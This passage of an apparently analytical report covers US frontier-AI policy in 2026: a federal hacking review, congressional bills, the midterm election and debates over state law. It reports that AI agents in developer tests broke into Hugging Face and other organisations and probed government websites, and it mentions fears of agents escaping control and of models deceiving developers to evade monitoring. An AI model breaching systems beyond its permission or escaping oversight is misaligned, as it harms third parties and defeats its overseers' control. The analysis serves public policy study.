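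### Did dual use bring oversight forward?

The timing and scope of the review support the view that security concerns overcame a policy against regulation. Trump signed the order less than two months after Mythos Preview appeared, and the review tests only for hacking. The administration created no comparable federal review for AI used in hiring or lending, and it was trying to stop the states from regulating those uses. Export law also covers dual-use technology, so the Commerce Department could issue the June directive without waiting for Congress.

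The record since 2023 is less clear. Biden's order of that year also relied on a defence law and applied to what it called "dual-use foundation models". Security concerns therefore led to an early reporting duty, which a growth policy then removed. From January 2025 to June 2026, no federal order required or organised a general review of frontier models. The voluntary review of 2026 was in one respect weaker than the 2023 duty, because a developer could refuse it.

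Security concerns also had uneven effects. The administration that closed Fable 5 to British users had agreed to sell advanced chips to approved customers in China. Nvidia had the president's support, while Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, the directive treated similar models differently. But OpenAI also held talks with the government, and the restriction ended quickly, which suggests that the administration did not only want to punish Anthropic. A company's political standing affects whether officials use the legal powers that a dual-use danger may give them.

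The other view is that the restraint of 2025 forced the government to improvise in 2026. Asad Ramzanali, a technology official under Biden, told Axios that reviewing powerful models was now the right course "but we should never have been here". If companies had kept reporting their tests through 2025, officials would have had results from many models to compare. Those results would have helped in June, when the central dispute was whether Fable 5's flaw was worse than those of models already on sale.

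Keeping the old duty would not by itself have prevented the dispute. Government testers had already examined Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The problem was that they had no agreed measure of severity, and the 2023 order had not supplied one. The industry could also have written a measure, but it began to press for one only after the directive.

The government also learned something useful by waiting. Biden's order selected models by the computation used to train them, because nobody yet knew which abilities would be dangerous. The 2026 order selects them by measured hacking ability, which is closer to the actual risk and avoids Newsom's objection that a large model may be harmless. But the government could have learned this while keeping the reporting duty.

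Better testing would also have been cheap by the industry's standards. Raising the testing centre's budget from $15 million to $84 million would have cost $69 million a year, about one ten-thousandth of the $700 billion that five American companies were expected to invest in 2026.

Dual use therefore explains why a government opposed to regulation began to review frontier models. Its earlier restraint helps explain why it did so through a sudden letter, with few experts and no agreed standard. The restraint of 2025 does not fully explain what followed, because officials made new choices after they had seen what a frontier model could do. In the months after the directive, the White House kept its framework private, and the testing centre lost a director and stopped publishing.

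## What incidents, voters and legislatures changed in 2026

In earlier industries, governments often held back for years until a focusing event, such as the Exxon Valdez oil spill or the 2008 financial crisis, led them to act. The first serious candidates for such an event in AI came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks without constant human supervision) got into other organisations' computers without permission.

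By early December, Congress still had not passed a law on frontier models. But the bills before it had become much stricter since June, and an election had changed which party would decide on them.

### Who was affected, and when the public learned

According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, agents that the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its agents were responsible. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, later found that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

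On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April, so the public may have learned of the earliest breach three months or more after it happened. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident on 9 September. Later that month, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

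The Hugging Face breach fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event well, because it was sudden and both officials and the public heard of it within days. The Anthropic breaches fit less well, because the company chose when to reveal them. All these incidents harmed organisations and their computer systems, and that kind of harm is less vivid than an oil spill or a bank failure.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach at Hugging Face began in an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model. A rule aimed at this danger therefore has to cover what developers do with models internally.

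In the two-period example, a government does better to wait if the probability of danger is below 25 per cent, and the example assumes 20 per cent. A few real breaches like these could reasonably raise an official's estimate above 25 per cent for the danger of agents escaping control. They are much weaker evidence about other dangers, such as AI help with biological weapons.

Organised groups took up the incidents within weeks, as Birkland would expect. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups sent the Senate a letter citing the incidents and several whistleblowers. They asked for binding safety standards written by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for the states to go further. The signatories included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, so the campaign reached well beyond AI specialists.

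### Developers and employees call for a slower pace

In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could "kill us all in a decade". On 12 September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Amodei feared that agents working together might seize the whole internet in six months to a year, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

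Amodei set out possible legislation in a second essay on 30 November. He proposed risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and independent evaluators with almost the same access as employees. He also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The wait would slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones.

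Amodei still opposed a full pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build such AI first and that AI has great benefits. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* adds that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay slowed the company's own work, so it is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, but it is short and Anthropic chose its length.

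The executives' position resembles the middle range of Han and colleagues' race model, where developers would all be better off if everyone were cautious, but each does better by cutting corners. A developer in that position has a commercial reason to want a rule that also binds its rivals. A common rule would also preserve the lead of whichever developer is ahead when it takes effect, so it is hard to tell how much the executives are motivated by fear and how much by commercial interest.

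President Trump treated the calls as implausible. On 14 September he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and he dismissed the idea that AI would destroy the world as a "hoax". American aircraft makers asked for federal safety rules in the 1920s, but they expected those rules to bring in customers. The AI developers' request was more unusual because they were asking for limits on how fast they could improve their products.

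Others thought the executives were asking for too little. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligence", meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. AP reports that Irreplaceable, a new campaign group, wants to halt all frontier development to give Congress time to write good laws.

### Congress adjourns and the White House signs an accord

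When the executives made their appeal, the House of Representatives had one week left before a break that would last until after the November elections. Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. On 16 September, 107 Democrats asked him to cancel the break and hold votes on AI safeguards, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The House Science Committee approved 11 AI bills in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. The bills covered matters such as research and training. The main bill on frontier safety was before another committee and had not yet had a hearing.

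Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Senators left for the election break without advancing a comprehensive package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

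The calendar explains part of this delay, since a legislature can't write a complicated law in a week. But House leaders could have cancelled the break, and had been asked to. Johnson said he objected to haste, which does not by itself show that he wanted to protect the industry's growth.

On 29 September Trump, acting without Congress, signed an accord with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord relies mainly on voluntary measures, including safety checks by internal and external auditors, but leaves room for later regulation. AP notes that Trump encouraged the industry to police itself.

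In early October he created a Super Intelligence Force and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it, according to Gizmodo. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

This was faster than any statute could have been. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that missed the deadline would not break the law. Auditors also need a standard to judge a company against, and Congress had not set one. Nat Purser works for a research institute that wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer. She told AP that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful, because people find it harder to understand why the models act as they do.

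### What voters were worried about

On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They took at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30.

In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

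These results provide little evidence about frontier models. The poll combined AI with data centres, so it grouped people angry about electricity bills with people afraid of losing control of AI. The ballot measures concerned buildings that use land, water and power. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), the AI issues that candidates of both parties campaigned on were lost jobs, rising utility bills and the safety of children who use chatbots.

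Candidates sometimes campaign on both concerns. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, built his candidacy on opposition to local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development. Fewer data centres would leave developers with less computing power, but limiting their construction does not test a model or make it safer.

Electricity was the easier issue for Congress too. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from data-centre costs; no frontier safety bill had comparable support. The bill still faced amendments and a final vote, but the margin shows that many Republicans were willing to act on household electricity costs.

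In a September AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Earlier in the year, 65 per cent of Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 53 per cent of Republicans agreed. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cited the Annenberg result in June, a month before the Hugging Face breach. Most of the public already wanted more regulation before the summer's incidents, which may have made the issue more urgent without changing many minds.

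An exit poll also cannot show that AI caused the Democratic victory. Voters who say an issue mattered have not said which way it moved them, and some will have chosen their party first and adopted its concerns later. If AI mattered equally to both parties' voters, it may have changed few results. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections anyway. To measure AI's effect, researchers would need to compare similar districts where the issue was more and less prominent, or survey the same voters before and after they formed a view on it.

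### How the federal bills compare

Five versions of four bills show how far the proposals moved between June and December.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main duties | Power over a dangerous model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft of 4 June | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Safety plans, disclosure before release, audits every six months | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day | Blocks state rules on AI development for three years |
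| FRONTIER Act, introduced 23 July | Obernolte, Trahan and others from both parties | Safety plans, audits, incident reports | Commerce Secretary may suspend development, release or internal use | Blocks new state duties in three areas |
| FRONTIER Act, revision outlined 19 November | Trahan | As before, with wider incident reporting and audits of recursive self-improvement | Government may block a dangerous model | Overrides only weaker state laws |
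| SAFE AI Act, draft of late 2026 | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government safety standards, government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties | Commerce Secretary may block release or issue emergency orders | Allows stronger state laws |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent evaluation | No release without approval | Allows stronger state laws |

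The June draft applied its main duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that had trained a frontier model. These companies would have had to hire auditors licensed by the Commerce Department and give them full access to records, staff and systems. The draft also offered the department's testing centre $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That averages $100 million a year, more than the Institute for Progress estimated the centre needed.

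The draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or an AI system acting without meaningful human oversight. The draft's reporting rules had a gap that mattered after July. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws count a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring as a critical safety incident, while the draft did not. But the draft's definition of an incident did not require actual harm, so it could have covered some near misses that the state laws leave out.

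The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's work if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". That power covers internal use, so it could apply to a model like the one in the Hugging Face breach. Hashim and colleagues point out that the revised version still has no binding federal safety standards, so auditors would have fewer requirements to check a company against than under the SAFE AI Act.

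The MONITOR Act would go furthest before release, because companies would need the government's approval rather than just the absence of an objection. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. They are right about the government's influence over releases, but a statutory licence would also give companies a legal process that the administration's private talks lack. In September, Schiff had argued for independent monitors inside all AI companies (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). MONITOR relies on independent organisations to verify safety.

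The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities or how much the developer puts into developing them, and require set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that regulators could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. They rate the bill the strongest of the three later ones, but most of its measures would begin only after 18 months, although the emergency powers would apply almost at once.

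Anthropic's own draft bill, which requires a court order to halt a model, is milder. Reuters reports that the bill would also override some state laws. The journalist Shakeel Hashim argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the draft could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. That is plausible because the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 with a letter, without a court order. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

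### The dispute over state laws

The treatment of state laws changed most. The June draft would have overridden California's law on disclosing training data and parts of its law on marking AI-made content. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal rules. States would have kept their power over how people use AI.

Two technology trade groups supported the draft, while the trade union federation AFL-CIO and several consumer groups objected to its limits on states. The leaders of House Democrats' own AI commission said the draft could not be the basis for "productive dialogue", according to Hendrix. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought the loss of state laws made it harmful overall.

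Obernolte and Trahan had proposed that the industry accept audits in exchange for relief from differing state rules. In July they narrowed the relief so that it covered only new state duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's 19 November revision largely removed the relief by letting states keep any law that protected people better than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast notes that someone would still have to decide which law is more protective.

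Companies would gain much less from such a federal law, since they would have to follow the stricter state laws as well. Obernolte had not endorsed the changes by early December, although Trahan said they were still talking. Removing the relief made the bill more acceptable to Democrats and probably harder to pass with Republican votes.

### What the incidents changed in the bills

The incidents did not start the legislative effort. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft five weeks before the Hugging Face breach, and Bullock traces the shift in the policy debate to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model capable of hacking. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, too soon for the breach to explain much of the bill's text.

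There is better evidence that incidents influenced later bills. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published their outline on 19 November. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs cited models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The draft's provisions on internal testing and harm to third parties directly address that problem. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler also cited Hugging Face when they announced a bill that asks the federal standards institute to develop ways to track and control AI agents.

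Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown after certain incidents. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it.

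The change on state laws owes more to the election than to the incidents. House Democrats had objected to the June draft before any of the incidents became public, and Trahan outlined her revision 16 days after Democrats won control of the House. Their win gave her version of the bill the better chance of passing.

### The case against the bills

Juan Londono of the Cato Institute argues for light rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. He expects a White House veto threat to push Congress towards such rules (Londono 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). That threat is a reason to think a light bill could pass, but it does not show that the bill would prevent enough harm.

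A stronger argument against the stricter schemes is that the government may not be able to run them. The federal testing centre lost two directors in 2026 and had far less money than experts thought it needed. If a law required government approval for every frontier model and the centre could not test them in time, the law would delay useful models without making the approvals reliable. The 18-month wait in the SAFE AI Act would give the centre time to hire people and write standards, but it would also leave the public unprotected for longer.

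Companies also worry about protecting confidential information. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, said the June draft's audits and data-sharing could put trade secrets and private records at risk, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Confidentiality rules for auditors could reduce that risk, and the heaviest duties fell on companies large enough to afford good security. The risk would grow with the number of outsiders with access to a model, so evaluators inside companies would need strict security too.

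Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat who supports safety legislation, hears competition with China raised more often than any other objection. This objection is stronger against limits on the pace of development than against audits or incident reports, which need not delay a release. Liccardo wants American laboratories and universities to work with Chinese ones on shared testing methods. Senator Maria Cantwell, who may lead the Senate Commerce Committee in 2027, proposed a direct line to China for AI emergencies, modelled on the Cold War hotline with the Soviet Union. Either measure would reduce the risk that only one country takes precautions, but would not require China to slow down.

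The June draft also addressed the fear that a bad rule would last forever. Its transparency and audit duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

### A president with a veto and committees with territory

Even with control of both chambers, Democrats could not pass a law on frontier AI alone. They would need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House if every member voted and every Democrat was in favour.

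In late 2026 several AI industry leaders were asking for some rules, while President Trump resisted anything that might slow the industry. Callander expects the resistance to come from the industry itself, but the industry's growth still mattered here, because Trump regards AI as a driver of the stock market. A law that a developer supports can therefore still face political opposition that the developer's own success helped create.

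Republicans differed in their views. Maloy, a Republican from Utah, was a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act. A White House letter had helped to stop a state AI bill in Utah. Moran was one of three leaders of a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation, which had more than two dozen members and plans to help write bills and assess the causes of serious AI incidents as they happen. These are small numbers compared with the 31 House Republicans whose votes a veto override could require.

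Committees were a second obstacle. The June draft touched the work of up to eight House committees, so its authors divided it into 11 bills. The FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, would give its emergency power to the Commerce Department. The AI Kill Switch Act, which went to the Homeland Security Committee, would give a similar power to the Homeland Security Department. Callander had warned against leaving several agencies in charge, which is more likely when each committee wants to oversee its own agency.

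A single committee on AI could settle some of these disputes. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker in January, had not ruled one out. By November, according to Lau and colleagues, a number of those due to lead existing committees were working to stop it, because a new committee would take subjects away from theirs. Senate Democrats kept Chuck Schumer, who had not stated a position on a joint committee, as their leader and passed over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported one.

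Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined AI bill in December. Lieu wanted the outgoing Congress to pass his kill switch bill. On 4 December AP found no clear consensus on which ideas would go into a final law. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, the first month of Democratic control, most of the Act's duties would begin in July 2028, two years after the Hugging Face breach.
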